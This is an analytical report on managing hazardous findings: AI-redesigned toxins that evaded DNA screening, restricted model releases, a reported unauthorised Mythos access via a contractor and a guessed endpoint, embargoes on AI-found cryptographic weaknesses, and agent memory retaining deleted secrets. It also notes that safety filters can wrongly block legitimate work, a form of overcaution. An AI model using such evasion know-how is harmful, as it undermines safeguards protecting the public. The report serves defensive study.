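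Horvitz took the work to a workshop that October. The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025) recounts that the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up the paper and told him he probably should not distribute it. The team instead treated the problem as a software flaw and told the people who could fix it. Jake Beal, who develops screening software at RTX BBN Technologies, helped work out whom else they could safely tell. They reasoned that they could include anyone who already had the tools and skill to repeat the experiment within a few hours. The rule makes sense for a finding that is easy to rediscover, because withholding it from such people protects very little.

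The full test covered about 76,000 designs based on 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Nobody made the designed proteins, so it is unknown how many would have been toxic. Detection improved greatly after the companies updated their software, though the published figures should be interpreted cautiously.

| | Share of redesigned proteins flagged |
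|---|---|
| Before the updates, one screening tool | About 23% |
| After the updates, average | 72% |
| After the updates, as other accounts give it | 97% |

eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* gives the first two numbers, while *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives the third. The most likely explanation for the gap is that 72% refers to all the designs and 97% only to those that software predicted were most likely to work. The second group matters more for safety. The 23% describes a single tool, so nobody should read the change from 23% to 72% as the average improvement.

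Microsoft and its partners worked on the updates confidentially for ten months. Unlike the officials who delayed the H5N1 papers, they had a repair to finish. Microsoft dates the preprint describing the process to December 2024. The main paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025. The project took about two years in total.

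Publishing the paper was harder. The team consulted government agencies and biosecurity experts, some of whom wanted full openness while others wanted restraint. According to The Tech, *Science* rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for other scientists to reproduce the work. Horvitz was not surprised, since the team had wanted to prevent the wrong people from reproducing it.

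The researchers published the paper and placed the sensitive data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation in Geneva. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the arrangement. The material is divided into several tiers, from low-risk summaries to the software itself. Applicants give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved applicants sign an agreement suited to the material, in which they promise not to share it. IBBIS can release material when the danger subsides, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the arrangement indefinitely.

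The tiers solved the journal's problem by giving scientists who doubt the results a way to check them. But once IBBIS has sent the data to an approved scientist, their protection depends on her promise and her computer's security. The agreement can deter her from sharing a file, but nobody can recall the file once it has been shared.

There is little evidence yet of how well the system works for unknown applicants. Neither Microsoft nor IBBIS appears to have published how many people have applied or been approved. A follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, July 2026), built on the restricted material. It tested whether the updated software could still recognise the redesigned proteins when a customer ordered their genes in short pieces. Two of the four tools did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of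 the other two did better than the old ones. However, most of the team, including an IBBIS employee, had also written the original paper, so the study doesn't show how an unknown applicant would fare. The study's own sensitive data also went to IBBIS.

Wittmann and colleagues also cite laboratory work with harmless proteins suggesting that current design tools struggle to produce a protein that both works and looks different enough to escape the updated screens. They expect such screens to become less effective as design tools improve. If that happens, some of the data may have to stay restricted much longer than the first ten months.

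### Hazardous models on a short list

Anthropic applied the same idea to a whole model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of software flaws. When it announced the model on 7 April 2026, it gave access to the members of Project Glasswing instead of the public, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

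Bloomberg reported two weeks later that a small group in a private online chat had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. The group reportedly used the access of one member, who worked for an Anthropic contractor, and guessed the model's online address from how Anthropic had named earlier models. Its members said they wanted to play with new models, not attack anyone. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through an outside supplier's systems and had found no sign that the access extended to its own systems.

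The intrusion required no advanced hacking. The contractor was already inside the security perimeter without belonging to the group the restrictions were meant to serve, like the computer administrators who could read secret files they had no need to see. A list of 50 organisations may cover thousands of people, and their suppliers add more. Providing the model as a service limited the damage, because the intruders could apparently only use the model, and Anthropic could shut them out. If they had copied its weights, Anthropic could have done nothing. Logging worked less well, since the intrusion became public through a journalist about two weeks after it began.

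Restricting access also makes a company's claims harder to check. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos and published its own results. But in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) point out that important parts of Anthropic's risk report were redacted and that outsiders still could not reproduce the safety evidence. They regard this as the most cooperative disclosure observable at the time.

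Axios reports that OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly later in 2026 but to limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers at first, because the model had reached the level the company calls "critical". In OpenAI's 2025 safety rules, that level included a model that could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

This approach gives ordinary customers most of a useful product, but the software has to distinguish dangerous requests from legitimate ones. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse and slow or stop it. Anthropic, whose customers had complained about refusals, was loosening its own controls at the same time. It said some users of its updated models would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Neither company's change alone shows whether safety improved or worsened, since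 fewer interventions could mean more accurate safeguards or weaker ones.

### Proving a finding without showing it

Many people need to know whether a finding is real but do not need to use it. A government deciding whether to replace a cipher, for example, wants evidence that somebody can break it. The finder can sometimes supply that evidence without revealing the method.

A cryptographic hash, which Anthropic used for its unpublished flaw reports, gives the least assurance, since the hashed document could be nonsense. A hash can also reveal a short text, because anyone who suspects what the text says can hash each guess and look for a match. In 2026, people recovered the title of an unpublished paper this way. Publishers can prevent this by adding a long random string to the text before hashing it and revealing both later, since a guesser would also have to get the string right.

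A demonstration is stronger evidence that a method works, and it can keep the method secret. In 1535 the Italian mathematician Niccolò Tartaglia won a public contest by solving 30 problems set by a rival, most or all of them cubic equations, without revealing his method. Someone who can break a cipher can do the same with keys that a sceptic has generated. The sceptic has to choose the keys at random, or the finder could prepare the answers in advance. Several tests are better than one, though a method that failed on one key in ten would still have about a 12% chance of passing 20 tests in a row.

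Demonstrations don't help when the attack would take years to run or require a machine that nobody has built. A zero-knowledge proof can help in some of these cases by convincing a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

For example, suppose Ruth claims she can colour a complicated map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour, and Daniel doubts it.

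1. Ruth colours the map in private, shuffles the three colours at random (all the reds might become blue), and covers every country.
2. Daniel picks one border.
3. Ruth uncovers the two countries on either side, and Daniel checks that their colours differ.
4. Ruth covers the map, shuffles the colours again, and they repeat the process.

Daniel sees only two different colours each time. Because Ruth reshuffles, he cannot piece together the colouring from one round to the next. But if Ruth is lying, at least one border has matching colours. On a map with 100 borders, Daniel has at least a 1% chance of finding it in each round, so the chance that she survives 1,000 rounds is at most

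(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that a computer can translate any claim with an efficiently checkable proof into a colouring problem of this kind, provided that secure encryption exists to replace the covers. Modern systems use faster methods and replace Daniel's choices with unpredictable numbers computed from a hash, so anyone can check the proof later without talking to Ruth.

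In March 2026, Google researchers and outside colleagues estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits (its basic units) could within minutes break the elliptic-curve cryptography that protects Bitcoin. Earlier estimates were about 20 times higher. No such computer exists, so they could not demonstrate the attack. They withheld the quantum circuit, which is the exact sequence of operations, and published a zero-knowledge proof that they had a circuit of the stated size for the central step and that it gave correct answers on thousands of test inputs.

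The proof covered only part of the headline claim. The number of physical qubits also depends on assumptions about how future hardware will correct errors, and experts had to judge those assumptions in the usual way. In April the security company Trail of Bits also found mistakes in Google's checking program and used them to produce an apparently valid proof that it had a better circuit, when it did not. Google corrected the program, and its own result was unaffected.

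Even a flawless proof reveals some information. Every rival learned from Google's proof how small a circuit was achievable, which is what Bostrom calls an idea hazard. But the proof also gave the people who had to plan the replacement of elliptic curves a much stronger reason to hurry than Google's word alone.

### Disclosure tiers for AI safety research

AI companies often claim that a model is safe enough to release while withholding the tests behind the claim, sometimes because the tests contain hazardous material. Two proposals from 2026 would allow such secrecy only under certain conditions. Navaie proposes four levels for alignment research in general, and Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

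| | Navaie | Vishwarupe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Public; public with redactions; vetted access; delayed release | Public; confidential review; restricted |
| Who examines the secrecy | The lead researcher, an independent safety reviewer and an outside expert | Conference reviewers, plus a panel of five to seven for the most sensitive claims |
| What the public learns | What kind of material is missing, who approved that and when they will reconsider | Whether the panel thinks the evidence supports the claim |
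| If outsiders cannot see the evidence yet | The authors register the restriction and release the material later | The authors have to weaken the claim |

The main difference is in the last row. Vishwarupe and colleagues would let a company mention a test that nobody outside may examine, but not use it to argue that a model is safe to release. This gives authors a reason to show the panel as much as they can. Navaie focuses more on ending the secrecy. Each restriction needs a date or condition for review, and anyone can challenge it. A second committee, with at least half its members new, then decides.

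Navaie's committee includes the researcher whose work it judges, though its members must sign their names to the decision. The NeurIPS panel would start with at most five papers per conference and spend 40 to 60 hours on each, which is far too slow for a laboratory whose models produce findings every day. A public log entry could attract attention if it described the missing material too precisely. Nobody has yet run either scheme, so the only evidence that they would work is their proposers' expectations.

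A laboratory with a hazardous finding could set a review date, let an independent panel examine the evidence, and claim in public only what the panel had confirmed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 experts, recommends tiered disclosure for models used to estimate AI risks.

### The advantage of rich institutions

Vetting tends to favour applicants whom the vetters already know. OpenAI limits its life-science programme to selected institutions that have service agreements with it, and tells them to request an application from their account representative. A small public laboratory without such an agreement cannot request an application, however good its reason for wanting access. Project Glasswing's best-known partners were among the world's largest companies.

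The companies have made some effort to widen access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups, which helps maintainers who could not have paid. OpenAI's broader programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, lets individual security researchers verify their identity. In April 2026, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of people. Admitting individuals is fairer to unknown experts, but an identity check doesn't reveal much about what someone intends to do.

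Shevlane offers two replies to the charge that structured access concentrates power. The first is practical: a secure service is expensive to run, especially for a university laboratory, so a shared hub could host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may use them. Governments or independent bodies could also set the rules and require a minimum of access for outside researchers. The second reply is that open release distributes power less evenly than people assume. It lets everyone use a technology but gives them no say in how others use it. Those who already have money, data or legal authority may gain most, since an employee, for example, cannot use a workplace surveillance system on her boss.

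The second reply is reasonable, but it does not help a health laboratory that needs a restricted sequence to test its own vaccine. The hub would help if someone paid for it. IBBIS is the closest thing to such a hub for research results. The endowment means it does not have to sell access, and its experts, not Microsoft's sales staff, review the requests. Asking applicants for an affiliation could still disadvantage a capable scientist who works alone.

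The other proposals offer less. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio* framework for managing access to biological AI tools bases its tiers on each tool's risk and calls for balancing security with equitable access. The principle is sound, but somebody still has to pay for checking applicants from countries where the checkers have few contacts. Navaie would require researchers to declare any privileged access to models, data or computing. Readers would then know about the inequality, but the declaration would not reduce it.

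Vishwarupe and colleagues would spread confidential reviews among several organisations, chosen for expertise rather than location, so that no single government or institute controlled them all. They name existing institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan, and expect others from the European Union and India. Spreading the reviews keeps authors from depending on one powerful reviewer, but it does not give researchers elsewhere a right to see the evidence themselves.

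## The cryptographic weaknesses AI found in 2026

In the second half of 2026, AI developers used nearly all of these measures to contain cryptographic weaknesses that their own models had found. They restricted access inside their companies, told governments, briefed outside experts under an embargo, and published some results while withholding others. This is the fullest test so far of containing findings from AI-run research.

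News coverage often mixed up three sets of findings, which differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

| Findings | What they affect | Who knew before the public | What the public has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's July results | HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, and a weakened version of AES | HAWK's designers, the US government, some academics and companies | Full papers |
| Anthropic's lattice papers | The mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, with no practical attack | Outside cryptographers and the US government | Full papers since 30 November |
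| Undisclosed weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately | Some of the cryptography in use today | The US and British governments | Confirmation that they exist |

### The July results

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages so that a recipient can check who sent them. It had reached the third round of a competition run by NIST, the American standards agency, after two years of expert review. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview then found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers intended.

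The standard version of AES that Mythos studied scrambles data in ten rounds, and the attack works only if there are seven. It is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best attack. However, the attacker would first have to get the key's owner to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, which nobody could do in practice. Two researchers needed nearly a month to be confident that the method was correct.

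Mythos also broke a weakened, 13-round version of LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, in under an hour on a desktop computer. The full cipher has 24 rounds, so the attack has no immediate practical use. Anthropic described the result only briefly because it wanted to study the attack further before publishing the details.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and gave advance copies of the results to the US government and industry partners. On 28 July, with no deployed system at risk, it published full papers on the HAWK and AES attacks, along with some of its researchers' prompts and part of the model's reasoning.

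Secrecy about HAWK might not have lasted. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and applies well-known tools more thoroughly. The person directing Mythos was also not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Anyone with a comparable model could probably have found the same attack.

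Anthropic ended its July announcement by asking what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that immediately affected real systems. The company may already have been close to needing an answer. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports, without naming his sources, that the leading AI companies and the Trump administration had been discussing encryption privately since the summer.

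### The embargo on the lattice papers

Most public-key cryptography in use today depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers or of a related problem about elliptic curves. A large enough quantum computer could solve both. Post-quantum cryptography instead uses problems that nobody knows a practical way to solve, even with a quantum computer. Many of these problems involve lattices, which are regular grids of points.

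Anthropic's main lattice paper describes a quantum algorithm for some of the problems behind two of the new standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. As the lattices get larger, the computation needed for the attack grows much more slowly than experts had expected. But it starts from a very high level, and CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The algorithm gains its advantage as each component of the lattice grows, but the two standards increase security by adding more components of the same size. Anthropic's other three papers strengthened the case for lattices without the special structure the algorithm exploits.

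Anthropic shared the results with several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) compiled a timeline of the last days, which the table combines with other accounts.

| Date in November 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 16th | Outside cryptographers receive the results |
| 25th | Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, writes that AI companies are almost certainly sitting on major cryptographic discoveries |
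| 26th | *Nature* publishes an article speculating about a breakthrough |
| 29th | Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur who has been briefed, posts a hash of the main paper's title; a new review group's website appears |
| 30th, 7:10 a.m. | Michael DeBono recovers the title from the hash |
| 30th, 6:01 p.m. | Anthropic announces the papers, and the review group's assessment appears |

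By then some of the rumours were much worse than the truth. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) recounts speculation that AI models were close to solving P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. A practical method for solving all such problems would undermine most modern encryption.

Hoskinson had hashed the title without adding a random string, so anyone could test guesses. DeBono used Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Fable models to suggest plausible titles until one matched. A guess has to be exact, but specialists' titles are fairly predictable. If a title has ten uncertain places with four likely wordings in each, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, combinations. An ordinary computer can hash a million short texts in about a second.

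More than 20 cryptographers formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) that weekend to give an outside judgement of Anthropic's results, but its launch accidentally caused alarm. A cryptic social media post directed people to its website, which listed eminent members and promised a statement. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that many people took a body created to calm speculation as evidence of catastrophe. A permanent group would avoid this problem because its website would exist before there was anything to review. CIRG could also have waited one more day and published its website and assessment together.

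The existence of the result leaked early, and its title leaked 11 hours before publication. From the title, a specialist could tell which lattice problems the algorithm solved, that it needed a quantum computer and roughly how its computing requirements grew. In *Now It Can Be Told*, Aaronson (2026) explained most of this several hours before the paper came out. But he added that nobody outside would understand how the algorithm worked until Anthropic released it. Nobody is known to have leaked the method.

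That success is not very impressive. Even if 50 people knew the method, they would have had a 98% chance of keeping it secret for two weeks at the leak rate used earlier, 0.01 per person per year. They also had little reason to leak an attack that nobody could use. The embargo shows how hard it is to hide that a secret exists, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the same people would protect a dangerous method for a year.

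### Handling the undisclosed weaknesses

In their statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that, among other steps, they had reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings, and tightened security around their most capable models. They were also adding safeguards to their commercial and internal models to stop them from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They did not say how many people can see the findings, so outsiders cannot estimate the risk of a leak.

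The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries as well as their methods. The dates could help a rival work out which generation of models could find the weaknesses, and so how soon its own models might do the same. The companies also haven't said whether they both found the same weakness.

The first official warning had come three days earlier, on 2 December, when the NSA told owners of the most sensitive American networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) lists six actions the NSA recommended, starting with an inventory of where an organisation uses cryptography and ending with isolating and monitoring systems that cannot be upgraded. The NSA attributed part of the urgency to discoveries that AI companies had disclosed to the government. That day it also joined two other American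 agencies in stating that the advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Eight large technology companies backed the call to migrate.

Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), confirmed on the record that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms in current use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He expected it to remain a matter for national security agencies and beyond the reach of criminals. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, so his confirmation is not fully independent. It is still stronger evidence than an anonymous briefing, because a named official would have to answer for it if it proved false.

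Reports of other steps rely on unnamed sources. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a *New York Times* article that cited people familiar with the matter. They said the NSA had asked both companies to pause cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency. The NSA made the request weeks earlier, before the rumours began. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* relays a similar *Financial Times* account, in which the NSA wanted only tightly defined teams to do such research.

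Neither the NSA nor the companies have publicly confirmed this request. VandeHei also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company agreed. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release. *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), an AFP story in Khaleej Times, interprets this as apparent confirmation that the tests are continuing. That could be consistent with the reported request if a small approved team is running them.

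*Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (int08h, 2026) quotes an article in *The Information* about Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen reportedly told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems that might break cryptography, because a breakthrough could "melt the internet". He may have been responding to the NSA or acting on his own judgement.

If these reports are right, the NSA asked companies not to do some of the research, which goes further than its voluntary review of cryptography papers in the 1980s.

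It is unclear how close the weaknesses come to a practical attack. VandeHei writes that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. He includes Google, to a lesser extent, among the companies that reported unexpectedly fast progress to the government. His account fits the official statements, since an attack that needs an enormous amount of computing would threaten a few valuable targets long before it threatened ordinary bank customers.

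### Whether the repairs reveal the target

The companies did not name the affected algorithms, but outsiders can see which algorithms defenders replace first. Within two days of the NSA's warning, many cryptographers suspected P-256, an elliptic curve that websites use to prove their identity and to agree on encryption keys.

Part of the evidence comes from the NSA, which advises operators to look first for elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, both of which are larger than P-256. According to Le Fil IA's *Filippo Valsorda déduit de l'avis de la NSA que les courbes elliptiques* (2026), the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda inferred from this advice that the target was 256-bit elliptic curves.

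This clue is weaker than it looks, because the NSA had already dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015. Keenan Skelly, a security executive quoted by gHale, says the approved algorithms haven't changed and only the urgency is new. The NSA would probably have exempted the same curves even if the discovery concerned something else. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* reports that the NSA also wants operators to remove weaker Diffie-Hellman options, so its advice was not aimed only at elliptic curves.

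Google's response was more revealing. On 3 December it announced that from 15 March 2027 its Chrome browser would show a full-page warning on any site whose certificate chain includes an authority that signs with P-256. Martin's *Chrome to ditch widely used cryptography as rumors of ‘break’ circulate* (2026) notes that Google did not explain why it had singled out this curve. Google recommended P-384 or RSA with 3072-bit keys as a temporary replacement, according to *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post. This advice suggests that the weakness does not affect RSA and affects P-256 more than P-384. Google may have inside information, if VandeHei is right about its talks with the NSA.

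Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, also announced that it was moving away from P-256, but its decision adds little evidence because it was probably relying on the same public clues as everyone else. The company said it had no inside information. It assumed that somebody had made a major advance that didn't require a quantum computer against at least one widely used public-key system, and that well-funded states might be able to use it against valuable targets.

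Wang (2026), in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, goes further and suspects that the NSA dropped the curve because it already knew the weakness. This is conceivable, since the agency had earlier kept its knowledge of differential cryptanalysis secret. But preferring longer keys for top-secret networks is ordinary caution, and the NSA could have done so without knowing of an attack.

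The clues point fairly strongly to 256-bit elliptic curves, though neither the companies nor the NSA has confirmed it. *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning* (2026) quotes the cryptographer Nadim Kobeissi, who thinks P-256 belongs to a family of curves that the discoveries "partially weakened". He sees no sign that the browser makers believe anyone can break P-256 in practice today.

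Revealing the target probably did limited damage. Nearly all older public-key cryptography relies on RSA, Diffie-Hellman or elliptic curves. A rival that did not know which was weak could have its models search all three for weaknesses, so the clue might save it two-thirds of the effort. Knowing that such a search can succeed probably helps a rival more, and the NSA confirmed that in its first announcement.

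Google also could not have organised the replacement secretly. Just over half of the hundreds of millions of certificates issued in November contained a P-256 key. More than 60 certificate authorities use P-256, and their customers have to know what to replace. Defenders could hide the target only by replacing every older algorithm at the same speed, which would take much longer.

### The dispute over silence

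Much of the criticism of Anthropic concerned the two weeks before it published the lattice papers. Aaronson wrote that he did not understand why the company had not released them once rumours began, since they posed no imminent threat. Kobeissi, who had received a draft, publicly assured people on 30 November that the result did not affect Bitcoin or Ethereum as they currently work. According to The Block, he asked after publication why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle" and left people like him to reassure the public.

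Their criticism of the lattice embargo is persuasive because Anthropic could have announced that the coming papers contained no practical attack on deployed encryption and still revealed nothing about the method.

But Anthropic probably knew about the undisclosed weaknesses by then, because the NSA reportedly made its request before the rumours started. If so, the company could not honestly have said that its models had found nothing affecting current encryption. If it had given an assurance only about the lattice papers, careful readers would have asked what else it had found. Kobeissi's assurance was correct, but two days later the NSA announced that other discoveries affected systems in use. When a company publicly confirms that each harmless finding is harmless, its silence about a harmful one is much easier to notice.

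Knodel thinks journalists and commentators should have waited for the disclosure and relied on independent cryptographers to judge it. That is good advice for journalists, but people whose savings depend on a cipher have a reason to act on rumours. Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies fell sharply during the week of the warnings, while cybersecurity shares rose.

At first, the official announcements did little to clarify the danger. The NSA demanded immediate acceleration in replacing vulnerable cryptography on the same day that it joined other agencies in denying an immediate, widespread threat. The two positions are compatible if replacement takes years and the danger is still distant, but Caputo and colleagues report that even cybersecurity experts struggled to tell how serious the situation was. The companies and the government coordinated their statements on 5 December partly to avoid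 similar confusion.

### The dispute over slowing research

The other disagreement is about whether companies should keep looking for weaknesses at all. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer at MIT who won the Turing Award, supports caution in disclosing discoveries but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of laboratories, so slowing legitimate work does not stop adversaries from making them. Anthropic and OpenAI cite her argument in their statement. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, and both AI companies want to continue their research, so none of them is disinterested.

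According to VandeHei, one fear among American intelligence officials is that China could steal the companies' work and use it to make progress on breaking encryption. The Greek news site Tothemaonline mentions a *Financial Times* report about gaps in the two companies' protection of their advanced models against state espionage. A pause would limit how much there is to steal, but it would not stop someone else from reaching the same result independently.

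Goldwasser and the officials are both partly right, because different kinds of research carry different risks. Once defenders know they must replace P-256, for example, an even faster attack on it helps them little but could help a spy a great deal. The case for a pause or a very small team is therefore strongest for work that improves a known attack. Testing the replacement ciphers is much more useful to defenders, because they can still change their plans before they install those ciphers everywhere. The lattice papers provided such a test by showing which kinds of lattice deserve more confidence.

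Giving the NSA control over the small team would also create a conflict of interest, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks foreign ones. It could benefit from keeping a weakness secret longer than defenders need. Its public call for faster replacement suggests it is not doing so here, but outsiders cannot check this.

CIRG wants AI companies to share more with cryptographers, including which systems they tested, which ones resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each. Negative results would help designers choose between replacements. But while a dangerous finding remains secret, a complete list of the systems that resisted would reveal which ones did not. Companies could avoid this by publishing negative results only for the new ciphers until people have replaced the old ones.

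### Migration dates and rediscovery

The secrecy will be most useful if people replace the affected cryptography before anyone else finds the weakness. The table applies the earlier survival formula to several planned dates, counting from 6 December 2026 and ignoring leaks. The three rediscovery rates are illustrative because nobody knows the real one.

| Date | Planned change | Chance of no rediscovery at 0.1 a year | At 1 a year | At 3 a year |
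|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 March 2027 | Chrome stops trusting authorities that sign with P-256 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| 30 June 2027 | Anthropic and OpenAI finish moving their own systems | 0.95 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Mid-2028 | Ethereum's core network becomes resistant to quantum and AI attacks | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| End of 2030 | Britain's highest-priority systems finish moving | 0.67 | 0.02 | Under 0.001 |
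| End of 2035 | Britain's migration is complete | 0.40 | Under 0.001 | Under 0.001 |

A rate near 1 is probably more realistic than 0.1. Two companies found weaknesses in current cryptography within months, even if they did not find the same ones. Money seems to be a small obstacle, since each of Anthropic's July results cost $100,000. A rival's main obstacle is getting a good enough model, and unreleased models found both the lattice results and the undisclosed weaknesses. Rivals also need skilled people to tell a real attack from a plausible mistake. But other developers are also improving their models.

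Academics are already publishing related work. Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes an algorithm for solving the mathematical problem that protects elliptic-curve cryptography, which researchers in Bochum, Germany, published in late October. The algorithm builds on an advance that OpenAI and Anthropic had separately announced that month. For very large curves, it is faster than any earlier general method, and it doesn't need a quantum computer. The researchers gave no concrete estimate of the computation needed to attack P-256, so their method may be useless against it. Outsiders don't know whether the undisclosed weaknesses are related, but many experts now have a reason to look for improvements.

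The plans for 2027 therefore have a reasonable chance of finishing before a rediscovery, while those for the 2030s should not depend on secrecy. After a rediscovery, the cost of the attack would be the main protection for slower organisations, and it could fall as methods improve. Britain has not brought its deadlines forward. CNA's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat but risk not immediate* gives the same timetable, ending in 2035, though Whitehouse said organisations should stop treating the deadlines as optional.

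The lattice papers lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the structure behind the replacements, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. CIRG still recommends continuing the migration, because breaking the older systems would take a far smaller quantum computer than the new attack needs. It suggests choosing the highest security level an application can support and combining two ciphers based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both.

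Whitehouse said that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic. Certificates are further behind, and the head of one security company told gHale that it sees no post-quantum certificates among its customers. Replacing the encryption first is sensible because spies are already storing traffic that they may be able to decrypt later. Someone who breaks a certificate's key can impersonate a website from then on, but generally cannot use that key to read old recordings of modern connections.

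Devices with cryptography built into their hardware will take longest to move to quantum-resistant algorithms. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the NSA's next deadline is 1 January 2027, when most new equipment bought for national security systems must support these algorithms. Older devices of this kind will remain vulnerable until their owners replace them.

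## Containment when AI systems do the research

Breit's committee could hold back a fission paper because few copies existed, few laboratories could repeat the work, and its experts had time to read every manuscript and could usually tell which were dangerous. The other older measures depend on much the same conditions. AI-run research weakens all of these conditions, although in one respect it makes a secret easier to contain.

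### Where the copies are

Suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, finds a weakness in a cipher overnight. It describes the weakness in its working notes, writes test programs, saves them to a shared folder and messages other agents on the project. The laboratory's software logs all of this, and a backup copies the logs. By the time a person reads about the finding in the morning, nobody may know how many copies exist. If the laboratory trains a new model on its research logs, that model may learn the finding too.

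Many agents also have a long-term memory, which they search for notes when they start a new task. A language model writes most of these notes, sometimes by summarising older ones. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) counted 967 such notes after a test with 2,795 conversational turns. Deleting the original message does not delete the notes. Deleted text can also survive in unused parts of a database, in index files and in backups. The memory program mem0 wrote the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) lists audit records as another place where deleted text can survive, so the logs that help a laboratory catch a leaker may also contain the secret.

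In *MemCut*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested how well secrets can be deleted from an AI assistant's memory. They planted 456 secrets in long simulated conversations. Some messages stated a secret outright, while others held clues that revealed it only in combination. For example, a contract might name a firm, a filing the firm's owner, and dinner records the owner's spouse. The researchers then deleted the messages that stated the secret and every note derived from them. In the simplest memory design, this reduced the share of secrets the assistant could produce from 91–95% to 57–60%. But across all designs, a model given the surviving clues directly could still work out 85–99% of the secrets. Even after a language model chose ten more messages to delete, 39–76% were recoverable, although deleting the right five would have been enough for any secret.

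Recovery fell to zero when the researchers removed every clue they had planted. A laboratory has no such list of clues, but it can give each sensitive run its own memory, files and logs, and delete them together. A fresh copy of the model then has no information about the run. Nobody could erase a Los Alamos physicist's memory of the work, so in this respect an AI system is easier to contain than a person. Before deleting anything, the laboratory would have to move whatever defenders need into a compartment, and deletion doesn't remove a copy that an agent has already sent elsewhere.

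Selective deletion is much less reliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that none of the mainstream memory systems it tested consistently forgot what users asked them to. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) points out that an agent can also use its tools to look up a deleted fact again. A laboratory therefore has to close off every source at once.

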